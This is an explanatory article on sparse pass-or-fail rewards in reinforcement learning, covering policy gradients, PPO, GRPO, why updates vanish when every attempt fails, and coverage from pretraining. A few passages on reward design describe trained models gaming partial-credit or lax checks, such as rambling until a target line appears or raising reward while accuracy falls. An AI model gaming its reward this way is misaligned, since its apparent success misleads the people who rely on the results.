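# Sparse binary rewards in reinforcement learning, and how demonstrations and synthetic trajectories make unsolved tasks learnable

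## Policies, pass-or-fail rewards and policy gradients

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, a scoring rule turns the attempt into a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers use it to train game players and robot controllers, and more recently to improve the reasoning of large language models. In many of these applications, the score arrives only at the end of the attempt and is either 1 for complete success or 0 for anything else. The program can learn from such scores as long as some attempts succeed. When none do, learning stalls, and recorded solutions from people or other machines are one way to get it started.

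*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) shows the difficulty with a small puzzle. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters was given a list of the connections in a star-shaped network, with ten branches of length ten running out from a central point. The model had to write out the path from the centre to the tip of one named branch, and it scored 1 for a correct path and 0 for any other answer. Prakash and Buvanesh trained it with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and with three more elaborate ones. All four ended with a success rate of zero, although the two slowest ran for about five times as long as the others.

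The failed runs had no successes to build on. The algorithms themselves were sound, since all four mastered a version with three short branches, which the model already solved about one time in five before training. The model was also able to learn the big star, and did so once the experimenters changed the training data. To see where a first success can come from when the learner's own attempts don't supply it, we need to know fairly exactly how a score changes a learner.

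### Policies, attempts and success probability

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. Here the rule is always a neural network, and training means adjusting its parameters, written θ. A trajectory, or rollout, is one complete attempt, from the start to the point of scoring. The horizon is the maximum number of actions allowed in an attempt.

In the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player's character starts on a platform in an underground chamber and has to climb down ladders and jump over a rolling skull to reach a key. The situation is the picture on the screen, and an action is a joystick move or a button press. Suppose the score is 1 if the character gets the key before losing a life, and 0 otherwise.

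The other running case is a mathematics problem that Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, took from the AIME, an American school competition. How many pairs of integers (x, y), both between −100 and 100, satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0? The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67, and the pair (0, 0) turns up in both, so the answer is 117. For a language model working on this, the situation is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the horizon is the limit on the length of the answer. The probability of a whole solution τ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

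π(τ) = π(a₁ | s₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · π(a₃ | s₃) · …

where s is the situation at each step and a the action. In a game, the product also contains the probabilities of the game's own responses.

The reward r is sparse and binary in both cases. A solver whose only mistake on the AIME problem is counting (0, 0) twice will answer 118 and score 0, the same as a page of gibberish. The chain of unscored actions can also be very long. Clay and colleagues put the best-known successes of reinforcement learning in games at 250 to 3,000 actions per attempt, while a long exchange with a language model can exceed 10,000.

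The success probability p is the chance that one attempt by the current policy scores 1 on a given task. Clay and colleagues measured p at about 3.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the AIME problem, with five successes in 128 attempts. When p is zero, or too small for a success to appear in a feasible number of attempts, the learner is in the zero-success regime, as it is on the big star puzzle.

A related quantity is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds:

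pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a probability p of 3.9% of passing, pass@8 is about 27% and pass@128 is above 99%. Evaluators often estimate pass@k more directly. For example, Ding (2026), in *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)*, drew sixteen attempts per problem and checked whether any of the first k passed.

### REINFORCE and the baseline

The aim of training is to maximise the expected reward, J(θ) = E[r], averaged over the attempts that the policy generates. With one task and a binary reward, J equals p. An algorithm could increase J by following its gradient, the direction in parameter space in which J rises fastest. But it can't differentiate the score, because the checker is a separate program and the game is a black box.

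Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave a way round this under the name REINFORCE. Write J as the sum, over all possible attempts, of π(τ) times r(τ). Only π(τ) depends on the parameters, and its gradient ∇π(τ) equals π(τ) ∇ log π(τ). The sum therefore turns back into an average over attempts, which sampling can estimate:

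∇J(θ) = E[r ∇ log π(τ)]

In practice one subtracts a number b, the baseline, from the reward:

∇J(θ) = E[(r − b) ∇ log π(τ)]

The factor ∇ log π(τ) is the direction in which to change θ to make this attempt more likely. It is a sum with one term for each action, and the game's responses drop out because they do not depend on θ. The factor (r − b) sets the size and sign of the step, so the update makes an attempt and all its actions more likely if it scored above the baseline and less likely if it scored below.

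Without a baseline, a failed attempt has weight zero and leaves the parameters unchanged. Williams pointed out that for a single two-way choice with a 0-or-1 reward, this is the same as an older rule called linear reward-inaction. If the baseline b is the expected reward, failed attempts also change the parameters. The difference r − b then estimates the advantage, which is how much better an attempt did than expected.

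Subtracting b does not bias the gradient. The probabilities of all attempts add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the average of ∇ log π(τ) is zero, and multiplying it by b leaves it at zero. This holds as long as b does not depend on the attempt whose reward it is subtracted from.

The choice of b affects how noisy the gradient estimate is. For example, suppose a policy makes one yes-or-no choice, each with probability ½, and only "yes" succeeds. If a single logistic parameter controls the choice, ∇ log π is +½ for "yes" and −½ for "no". With b = 0, the estimated gradient is ½ after a success and 0 after a failure, which averages to ¼. With b = ½, it is ½ × ½ = ¼ after a success and (−½) × (−½) = ¼ after a failure, so the average is the same but there is no noise. Real tasks are never this simple, but this effect is why nearly every policy gradient method has a baseline of some kind.

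### PPO and its critic

Plain REINFORCE uses a batch of attempts for one update and throws it away. Taking several steps on the same batch would be cheaper, but Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that this often changes the policy far too much. Their remedy, PPO, compares the policy under training, π, with the policy μ that generated the attempts. For each action it forms the ratio ρ = π(a | s) / μ(a | s) and maximises

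E[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)]

Here A is the action's advantage, and "clip" keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε commonly 0.2. Suppose an action had probability 0.10 when μ took it, and its advantage is positive. Raising its probability improves the objective up to 0.12, but not beyond. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability improves the objective only down to 0.08. Because of the minimum, a change in the wrong direction still counts in full.

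Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82 on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The same objective without any limit averaged −0.39, mostly because the policy ended up worse than random on one task.

PPO usually computes advantages using a critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward still to come from each situation. In Montezuma's Revenge, a good critic would predict a value close to 0 at the start and close to 1 just beside the key. If a jump over the skull raises the prediction from 0.1 to 0.3, that jump has an advantage of about 0.2. An accurate critic can therefore give different actions different credit even when the only reward comes at the end.

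Schulman and colleagues also allow an entropy bonus, where entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are. A policy that gives four actions equal probability has an entropy of 2 bits, while one that gives 97% to a single action and 1% to each of the others has about 0.24 bits and will seldom try anything new.

### GRPO and the group average

For language models the critic is expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, notes that it is typically about as large as the policy, and that a score on the last token alone makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. GRPO does without one. It samples a group of G attempts at the same problem and uses their average score as the baseline. The advantage of attempt i is

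Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and every token of the attempt gets this same value. The rest is close to PPO, with the same clipped ratio and, in the original version, a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the AIME problem and two of them arrive at 117. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, so the update moves probability from the six failed solutions towards the two that worked. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been 2.65, so a success counts for more when it is rarer. The method gives every step in a solution the same credit, so a pointless detour in a correct solution becomes more likely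 along with the rest. Only averaging over many attempts can correct this, which may be part of why *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question.

Later versions often skip dividing by the standard deviation, which according to *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) biases the objective without improving results. The advantages in the example then become 0.75 and −0.25. The group average includes the attempt it serves as a baseline for, which the proof above does not allow for. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that this is harmless when the model trains on its own fresh attempts. The update is just a constant multiple of the one obtained by averaging only the other attempts, 7/8 for a group of eight, and the step size absorbs that factor.

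### Data from outside the policy

All these formulas assume on-policy data, meaning attempts produced by the policy being trained. Off-policy data are attempts from any other source, such as an older version of the policy, another model or a person. Han and Hu explain that large training systems generate text with one piece of software and compute gradients with another. The two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, so even the current policy's attempts can be slightly off-policy.

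Weighting each attempt by π(τ)/μ(τ) gives an exact correction if μ could have produced everything that π can. For long texts, this weight is a product of thousands of ratios and can range over several orders of magnitude, so a few attempts may outweigh all the others. Many methods, including PPO, therefore correct token by token, which introduces some error.

A demonstration is a recorded successful trajectory that the learning policy did not produce, such as a person's playthrough of the first room or a written solution to the AIME problem. A demonstration produced by a machine, through search, heavy sampling or another model, is a synthetic trajectory. The simplest way to use either is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to give high probability to the demonstrated action in each recorded situation. For language models, this is usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT is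 closely related to the policy gradient. *DeepSeekMath* describes it as following the same ∇ log π, but with the weight fixed at 1 and trajectories taken from a dataset. Because the trajectories come from a dataset, the policy can learn from them even if none of its own attempts succeed.

### Why designers choose pass or fail

Given how little a binary reward conveys, it may seem odd that designers choose it so often. Much of the reason is cost. Comparing an answer with 117 takes one line of code, and running a unit test on a program takes little more. The same check serves for any number of attempts, and it does not care how the solver got there. Partial credit needs someone to decide what progress looks like. When Clay and colleagues built such a reward for the AIME problem, they used a second language model as a judge and five milestones from the known solution, all for a single problem.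 (It did work there, far better than the binary check.)

The other reason is that a policy can game partial credit by collecting it without finishing the task. In another experiment, Clay and colleagues trained models to produce an exact line from a film. For a model that had already learned the line through SFT, a reward based on edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the target) led to fewer exact matches than the binary reward, probably because a near miss received almost as much reward as an exact match. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) describes one in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When a model has learned to exploit a reward with several components, Verma advises gating that reward on correctness.

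Binary checks are harder to game, but they can still be gamed. In the film-line experiment, the check only tested whether the line appeared somewhere in the output, so the experimenters added a length penalty to stop models from rambling until it appeared. On the AIME problem, a lucky guess of 117 gets the same reward as a proof.

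## Why the update vanishes when every attempt fails

With a binary reward, the policy gradient is simply the gradient of the success probability p, and only the successful trajectories remain in the REINFORCE sum:

∇p = Σ π(τ) ∇ log π(τ), summed over successful τ

Among successful attempts, trajectory τ turns up with probability π(τ)/p. Taking a factor p out of the sum therefore leaves an average over successes:

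∇p = p · E[∇ log π(τ) | τ succeeds]

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) contains a three-line version of this derivation. The average on the right is the direction SFT would push the policy if someone trained it on its own successes. This average need not shrink as p falls, but the factor in front of it does.

In the earlier yes-or-no choice with a single logistic parameter, the average of ∇ log π over successes is 1 − p, so the gradient is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 when p is ½ and about 0.001 when p is 0.001, so the same step size moves the parameter about 250 times less. Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, prove more generally that the length of the gradient goes to zero as rewards become sparser, provided ∇ log π is bounded. At p = 0 the gradient is exactly zero. This also follows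 because p can't go below zero, and a smooth function is flat at its minimum.

In principle, maximising log p instead of p cancels the factor p, because the gradient of log p is the average of ∇ log π over successes alone. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares such objectives by the weight each puts on ∇p. At p = 0.001, the weight is 1 for the ordinary objective, about 32 for GRPO and 1,000 for log p. But the average has to be estimated from sampled successes. The paper's method averages ∇ log π over the successes in a group of attempts and makes no update if there are none. With sixteen attempts, its effective weight at p = 0.001 is therefore about 16 rather than 1,000.

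The reweighting does help when successes are rare. In an image classification test, REINFORCE made little progress from a low initial success rate even with many attempts per image, while the reweighted method came close to exact maximum likelihood training. For a maze task, though, the experimenters first gave the model a short round of supervised training so that its success probability would not start at zero. Davis and Recht state that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, no version of policy gradient will overcome the problem.

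### What a group of attempts can contain

A real training run has only a finite sample of attempts. In GRPO, if all G attempts at a problem fail, the group's average reward is 0 and every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. The same happens if all of them succeed. A group is informative only if it contains both outcomes, and Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give the probability of that as

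s(p; G) = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

For small p this is roughly Gp. If p = 0.001 and G = 16, the chance that all sixteen attempts fail is 0.999¹⁶, or 98.4%, and the chance that all succeed is negligible. So only about 1.6% of the groups carry any signal. The table gives the share of informative groups for other values.

| Success probability p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
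| 0.05 | 33.7% | 56.0% | 96.2% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.16% | 0.64% |

Larger groups are informative more often, but they also use more attempts. At p = 0.001, getting one informative group takes about 1,000 attempts on average, whether the group size is 8 or 64.

When every attempt in a group fails, the learner still finds out that those particular attempts don't work. It could use this information by keeping a fixed positive baseline, which gives each failure a negative advantage. But ∇ log π averages to zero over all attempts, so if every attempt fails, the pushes away from failures cancel on average and leave only noise in any one batch. Making the sampled failures less likely also shifts probability to other attempts, most of which are wrong too. *ANCORA* (2026) cites experiments in which training on wrong answers alone lowered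 the likelihood of correct answers that had not been sampled.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, tried a mild form of this. When a group's attempts all failed or all succeeded, they computed its success rate as if it had one extra success and one extra failure. A group of eight failures therefore had a success rate of 1/10, which gave each failure a small negative advantage. Average accuracy rose only from 31.8% to 32.2%, and some of that gain may come from the all-correct groups.

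### Rare successes and the standard deviation

How much extra weight GRPO gives a rare success depends on the standard deviation it divides by. With a binary reward this is √(p(1 − p)), so the advantage of a success is

(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

This factor is 1 at p = ½ and about 32 at p = 0.001. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) omits the division because the factor grows without limit as p approaches zero.

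In practice, the group size caps the advantage. GRPO uses the success rate observed in the group, which is at least 1/G if any attempt succeeds. The largest possible advantage is therefore √(G − 1), or 3.9 for a group of sixteen, however small the true p is. Without division by the standard deviation, a lone success in that group would have an advantage of 0.94.

How far the policy moves depends on the failures in the group as well. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that GRPO's update for one problem is exactly

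σ · (average ∇ log π of the successes − average ∇ log π of the failures)

where σ is the group's standard deviation, √(k(G − k))/G for k successes. For one success in sixteen σ is 0.24, compared with 0.5 for an even split. Without the division the multiplier is σ², which gives 0.06 against 0.25. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial problems, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved on the hardest ones while the undivided version stalled. The price is that a lucky guess gets the full 3.9 too, if it is the only "success" among sixteen attempts.

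None of this changes what happens at k = 0, where σ is zero with or without the division.

### What PPO's critic does with constant zeros

PPO compares each attempt with the critic's prediction, so its update doesn't vanish at once. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified form in which the advantage is R − V(s), where R is the final reward and V(s) is the critic's prediction from situation s. The critic trains on the squared error (V(s) − R)², which is smallest on average when V(s) is the mean reward from s. If every reward is 0, the advantage is −V(s), and the best prediction is 0 everywhere.

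An untrained critic's predictions are arbitrary, and usually not all 0. In Montezuma's Revenge, it might start out predicting 0.3 on the ladder and 0.1 beside the skull. Cho and Tran use a step-by-step advantage, r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the next situation and γ is a discount on later rewards. With γ = 1, walking from the ladder to the skull gets an advantage of −0.2 and walking back gets +0.2. The policy would learn to stay on the ladder, which has nothing to do with the key. Like any random change, such updates could lead to a success by accident.

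The critic's starting values matter even when there are rewards. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) reports that rescaling the rewards by a constant factor more than doubled PPO's score on three simulated robot tasks. It suggests that this worked because the rescaled rewards were closer to the untrained critic's predictions. When every reward is zero, rescaling has no effect, and the early advantages come entirely from the critic's errors.

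The errors shrink as the critic trains, and the advantages shrink with them. Zhou and colleagues train the critic alone for 30 steps before updating the policy. On a task with no successes, a warm-up like this would mostly remove the policy's random early movement.

However, many PPO implementations also divide the advantages by their standard deviation across the batch. If the critic's remaining errors are around 0.001, the division scales them up to around 1, and the policy keeps drifting. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) describes the same effect in the opposite case, where a policy has almost mastered its training problems and the true advantages are also close to zero. Removing the division in that case kept the advantages small and improved results on new problems. *How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget* (2020) also found the division harmful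 in robot navigation, and lists small standard deviations early in training as one of two suspected causes.

Without that division, once the critic predicts zero, only two terms can still move the policy. The entropy bonus makes the policy's choices more even, and the KL penalty, which penalizes drift from a reference model, pulls the policy back towards that model. Neither term depends on the reward, so neither steers the policy towards success. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) added both terms to GRPO on problems that their model could hardly ever solve, and about as many problems stayed unsolved as without them.

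In GRPO, the KL penalty likewise still applies when every attempt in a group fails. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, warn that this could make the policy drift or even unlearn things on hard problems. They set the penalty's starting weight to zero in their main runs, so they did not measure this effect.

If a success arrives after the critic has learned to predict zero, its advantage is close to 1, and it strongly affects PPO's update. Assigning credit to individual steps is harder. *Effects of Spectral Normalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that sparse rewards give a critic little to learn from and make its estimates noisy.

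### Impossible, rarely solved, or cut short

A row of zeros can mean that p is exactly zero, in which case more attempts won't help. This is less common than it looks, because a neural network normally gives every token some positive probability, so any correct answer that fits within the length limit has some chance of appearing. But p can be zero if the checker is wrong. If the answer key for the AIME problem had a typo and said 11.7, no correct solution would score 1. p can also be zero if the sampling settings exclude the least likely tokens and every correct answer needs one of them.

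Every attempt can also fail on a task where the success probability p is small but positive. More attempts do help here, and the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. When Qu and colleagues trained a model on a single hard problem, the reward often stayed at zero until one attempt succeeded, and the model then quickly learned to solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested extra sampling on a larger scale. They gave each problem eight attempts, then used the remaining attempts on problems where all eight had failed, adding two at a time until one succeeded. With the same total number of attempts as plain GRPO, the share of all-fail problems fell from 33.6% to 26.1% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 24.4% to 17.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

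Even if all k attempts fail, the success probability p may be above zero. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value that would produce k failures 5% of the time, so it satisfies (1 − p)ᵏ = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/k. The exact bound is 2.3% for 128 attempts, 8.9% for 32 and 31% for 8.

The AIME problem has a measured p of 3.9%, so 32 attempts would all fail about 28% of the time, and 8 attempts would all fail about 73% of the time. A filter based on 8 attempts would usually label the problem unsolvable, even though the model sometimes solves it.

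Sets of "unsolvable" problems are therefore likely to contain some that the model occasionally solves. Qu and colleagues tested their hard problems with up to 128 attempts, more than most researchers use, but a problem with p = 2.3% would still appear unsolved about one time in twenty. In training, 31% of groups of sixteen attempts at that problem would be informative. In their experiments, plain reinforcement learning eventually earned some reward on about 6% of the hard set. This may partly reflect rare successes that the test had missed and partly improvement carried over from other problems.

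Finally, the attempts may be failing because they reach the token limit. A language model that is cut off two lines from the answer scores 0, the same as one that was on the wrong track from the start. Qu and colleagues point out that a short limit makes problems look harder than they are, and they allowed up to 32,000 tokens when they selected their hard set. They also found that training on problems that only look hard because of the limit usually goes well, because the model learns to shorten its reasoning. This cause is easy to check for by counting how many failed attempts hit the limit, or by raising the limit and trying again.

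Leaving unfinished attempts out of training can backfire. Zhou and colleagues tried it with PPO on programming problems with graded scores and a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they dropped unfinished attempts from the training of both the policy and the critic, the reward among finished attempts rose, but the share of unfinished attempts climbed towards 100%. The policy was maximising its reward given that it finished, and had no training signal to finish. Dropping unfinished attempts only from the policy's update, and still training the critic on them, worked better.

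### How common the condition is

On hard training sets, it is very common for every attempt at a problem to fail. Qu and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on DAPO-MATH-17K, a set of about 17,000 math problems. With 32 attempts per problem and up to 16,000 tokens per attempt, the model solved fewer than half of the problems even once.

Agrawal and colleagues measured the share of problems on which two Qwen2.5 models earned zero reward, before training and after one pass through the data with GRPO.

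| Model size | Training problems | Before training | After one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
| 1.5 billion | DAPO-MATH | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| 7 billion | MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| 7 billion | DAPO-MATH | 79.2% | 77.5% |

A full pass of training barely reduced these figures. But they probably overstate how many problems were out of reach, because the training runs used only eight attempts per problem and cut answers off at 512 tokens for the smaller model and 2,048 for the larger. The larger model's 39.3% on MATH is especially surprising, since after training it solved about 62% of MATH-500, a related test set, with a single attempt per problem.

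Easier collections have fewer all-fail groups but more groups in which every attempt succeeds. Using the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection, Bay and Yearick calculate that in 44% of groups of eight attempts, either all eight would succeed or all eight would fail.

The evidence that all-fail problems hurt the final result is limited. Zhang and colleagues compared a stronger and a weaker version of GRPO at a series of checkpoints. For each version they recorded the share of all-fail problems and the test score, with the score divided by the better of the two at that checkpoint. The correlation was −0.86, so the version with more all-fail problems tended to do worse. This is weaker evidence than a correlation of that size would usually be, because it comes from repeated measurements of only two versions, and a better model will fail on fewer problems whatever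 made it better. The experiment with extra sampling is more direct, and its gains in accuracy were modest. The smaller model rose from 34.0% to 34.5%, which is within the noise, and the larger rose from 46.9% to 48.0%.

### Why training pipelines throw these problems away

If 35 of the 100 problems in a batch produce only failures, the update uses at most the other 65. It becomes smaller and noisier, and any computing time spent on gradients for the 35 is wasted. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, therefore drops every group whose attempts all succeed or all fail, and draws new problems until the batch is full. According to *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), DAPO's designers were reacting to a growing share of groups in which every attempt was correct. The same rule removes the problems that the model can't yet solve.

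Filtering keeps the batch full, but the model still has to generate the discarded attempts. If 35% of problems give only failures, filling a batch takes about 1.5 times as many problems as it holds. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes this objection and adds that many groups are unanimous only because too few attempts were drawn, so the filter discards problems that a larger sample would have shown to be useful. Filtering also doesn't make hard problems easier. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the share of all-fail problems was 34.5% with DAPO and 33.6% with plain GRPO for the smaller model, and 24.9% and 24.4% for the larger.

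Dropping an all-fail group loses nothing at that step, since its reward-driven update was zero. But the model may never learn from that problem if the problem isn't attempted enough times later. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001 and each visit allows sixteen attempts, the problem needs about 63 visits on average to produce one success, so a run that makes only a few passes through its data will most likely end without one.

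## What sets the chance of a first success

How many visits a problem needs before it yields a success depends on p, and p depends mostly on how many things must go right in a row. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the chance of reaching the first key as a product:

p(key) = p(get down ladder 1) · p(get down the rope) · p(get down ladder 2) · p(jump over the skull) · p(get up ladder 3)

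Each factor is the chance of getting past one obstacle, given that the character has got past the earlier ones. If each factor were 1 in 10, p would be 1 in 100,000. More generally, if N steps must all go right, each with probability q, then p = qᴺ, which shrinks exponentially as N grows.

Uniformly random play in this game earns a reward about once in half a million steps. A step is a single action and an attempt contains many of them, so p is higher than one in half a million. If a random attempt lasted 500 actions, about one attempt in 1,000 would reach the key. A large training run can include enough attempts to succeed at that rate. The one in Salimans and Chen used about 50 billion frames. But if the reward came only after a second task as hard as the first, the chance would fall to one in a million.

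The same arithmetic applies to written solutions. If each step of a 50-step derivation is right with probability 0.9, the whole derivation is right about 0.5% of the time. With a probability of 0.7 per step, it is right about once in 55 million attempts.

The formula covers a single route to success. If there are several routes, p is the sum of their probabilities. A mistake lowers p less if the policy can repair it later. For example, a model that corrects an arithmetic slip by redoing the line has fewer steps that it must get right the first time.

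### Vanishing gradients on a long chain

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of this for gradients. Its example is a chain of H + 2 states, with the agent starting at one end and the only reward at the other. In each state, one of four actions moves the agent towards the reward. The policy's parameters are its action probabilities.

Suppose the policy gives the right action a probability below 1/4 in every state. Proposition 4.1 states that the gradient of the expected reward then has a length of at most

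(1/3)^(H/4)

and that the same bound holds for all higher derivatives up to order H/(40 log 2H) − 1. With H = 1,000, this covers the first and second derivatives and puts both below 10⁻¹¹⁹, which a 32-bit number rounds to zero. Yet the policy is far from optimal. Its expected total reward falls short of the best possible by about H/8 or more, on a scale that ends at H + 1. (The constants are loose, and the stated range includes the gradient itself only once H exceeds about 560.)

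The higher derivatives matter because some optimisers use curvature to escape flat regions, and here the curvature is just as tiny. The bound also applies to exact gradients, so even a perfect gradient estimate would be useless in practice on this chain.

This result applies to methods that follow the gradient, and Agarwal and colleagues stress that the chain isn't hard for every algorithm. Older exploration methods such as E³ and R-MAX, which are designed to reach unfamiliar states, solve it with a number of samples that grows polynomially in H. Gradient ascent also works in polynomial time if the attempts start from a spread of states that covers the ones a good policy would visit. Starting episodes partway through a demonstration is based on the same idea.

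The same paper proves that natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the update, needs at most 2(H + 1)²/ε iterations to get within ε of the optimum on such a chain. But the proof assumes exact gradients, and a learner that estimates them from its own attempts would still receive only zero rewards.

Finally, the proposition assumes that the policy is initially unlikely to take the right action. A policy that already takes the right action 99% of the time completes a 100-step chain without a wrong action in 37% of its attempts.

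### What a pretrained model brings

A pretrained language model is often in this last position. The film line in the experiments by Clay and colleagues is the fourteen-word *Forrest Gump* quote about life and a box of chocolates. Picking fourteen words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000 would produce it with probability 10⁻⁴². Qwen2-7B, with no extra training, produced it in 3.5% of 10,000 samples, or about 79% per word. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B produced it in 0.48%, or about 68% per word. This modest difference per word compounds to a sevenfold difference over the whole line.

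Coverage is how much probability the starting policy already gives to successful trajectories. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure it by averaging 1/p over the training problems:

C = E[1/p(x)]

where p(x) is the chance that one attempt at problem x gets the highest possible reward. Since 1/p is the expected number of attempts before the first success, C is the average cost of finding one. A larger C therefore means worse coverage. The average is very sensitive to the hardest problems. With one problem at p = 0.5 and another at p = 0.001, C is (2 + 1,000)/2 = 501, and a single problem with p = 0 makes it infinite.

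C also bounds the chance of failure without any training. If one draws N attempts at each problem and keeps the best, the chance of missing an optimal answer is at most C/N.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coverage Principle* that pretraining helps later reinforcement learning mainly by providing coverage. According to Clay and colleagues' summary, they also argue that cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of pretraining quality, often predicts the outcome poorly. To see how, suppose model A gives a probability of 10% to the correct solution of each of 100 problems, while model B gives 77% to each of ninety solutions and one in a billion to each of the other ten. The two models have almost the same average log-probability, and so almost the same loss, but reinforcement learning could get started on all 100 problems with A and on only ninety with B.

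Pretraining discourages a model from giving very low probability to texts in its training data. The loss on a text is minus the logarithm of its probability, so a text with probability one in a billion has nine times the loss of a text with probability one in ten. According to Huang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues prove that predicting the next token implicitly promotes coverage.

### Finding a hidden answer

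If coverage is poor, a cleverer algorithm might still find the right answer quickly. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, show that in the worst case it can't. They use a slightly different measure, the largest ratio between the probability of a response under the policy one is aiming for, π*, and under the starting policy, π₀:

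C_cov = max π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

If only one response is correct, π₀ gives it probability p, and π* produces it nearly every time, then C_cov is about 1/p. The target π* is the policy that maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL penalty for drifting from π₀. The theorem states that an algorithm must either check at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples from the model of at least order

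min(C_cov, exp(R/β))

where R is the range of the rewards. (This form assumes that the model has enough adjustable parameters.)

The second term is there because the penalty limits how far π* can move. With β = 0.1 and R = 1, no response can become more than e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as it was under the starting policy. An answer that policy finds once in a billion attempts would appear about once in 45,000 attempts even under the optimal policy.

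In the proof, only one of many responses is good, and an algorithm has to find it. It can try parameter settings until one makes that response likely, but the number of settings to try grows exponentially with the number of parameters. It can instead sample from the starting model until the response turns up, which takes about C_cov draws.

Foster and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm, XPO, that needs only polynomially many reward checks however poor the coverage is, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently. The difficulty is therefore the computation needed to find a response worth checking, rather than the number of checks.

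The theorem describes the worst case in a simplified model where only the last layer is trainable. It also assumes that the learner can check only responses it has sampled from the model. A demonstration breaks that assumption by supplying the hidden response directly. Exploring token by token can also help. Under an extra assumption about what the model can represent, Foster and colleagues replace coverage of whole responses with coverage of single tokens, which can be far better because it avoids a long product over tokens.

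### Losing coverage during training

A policy's coverage changes as it trains on its own attempts, so good coverage at the start may not last. Huang and colleagues show that REINFORCE can make the best response rarer even while the expected reward rises.

Their small example has one prompt and 102 possible responses. The best response has reward 1 and a starting probability of 1/16, and the runner-up has reward 0.8 and a starting probability of 1/3. The other hundred have reward 0 and share the remaining 60%. Each response has its own parameter, whose gradient is the response's probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average reward). The average reward starts at 0.33, so the initial gradient is 1/16 × 0.67 = 0.04 for the best response and 1/3 × 0.47 = 0.16 for the runner-up.

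The runner-up therefore gains almost four times as fast and soon dominates. The average reward climbs towards 0.8 while the best response becomes rarer than it was at the start. By then the runner-up's advantage and the best response's probability are both close to zero, so both gradients are tiny and training stalls. Even with exact gradients, REINFORCE took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99.

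In the worst-case version, the best response starts at a probability of 1/6 and the runner-up's reward is 1 − 3ε. Before REINFORCE reaches a policy that stays within ε of the optimum, C must exceed e^(1/(4√ε))/7. With ε = 0.0001, the probability of the best response falls below one in ten billion before it recovers.

A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty strong enough to preserve coverage would also stop the policy from improving much. Huang and colleagues instead recommend using a strong penalty towards a recent version of the policy and updating that reference at intervals. In the small example, updating the reference every 100 steps cut the number of steps to 2,911, and updating it every 10 steps cut the number to 520.

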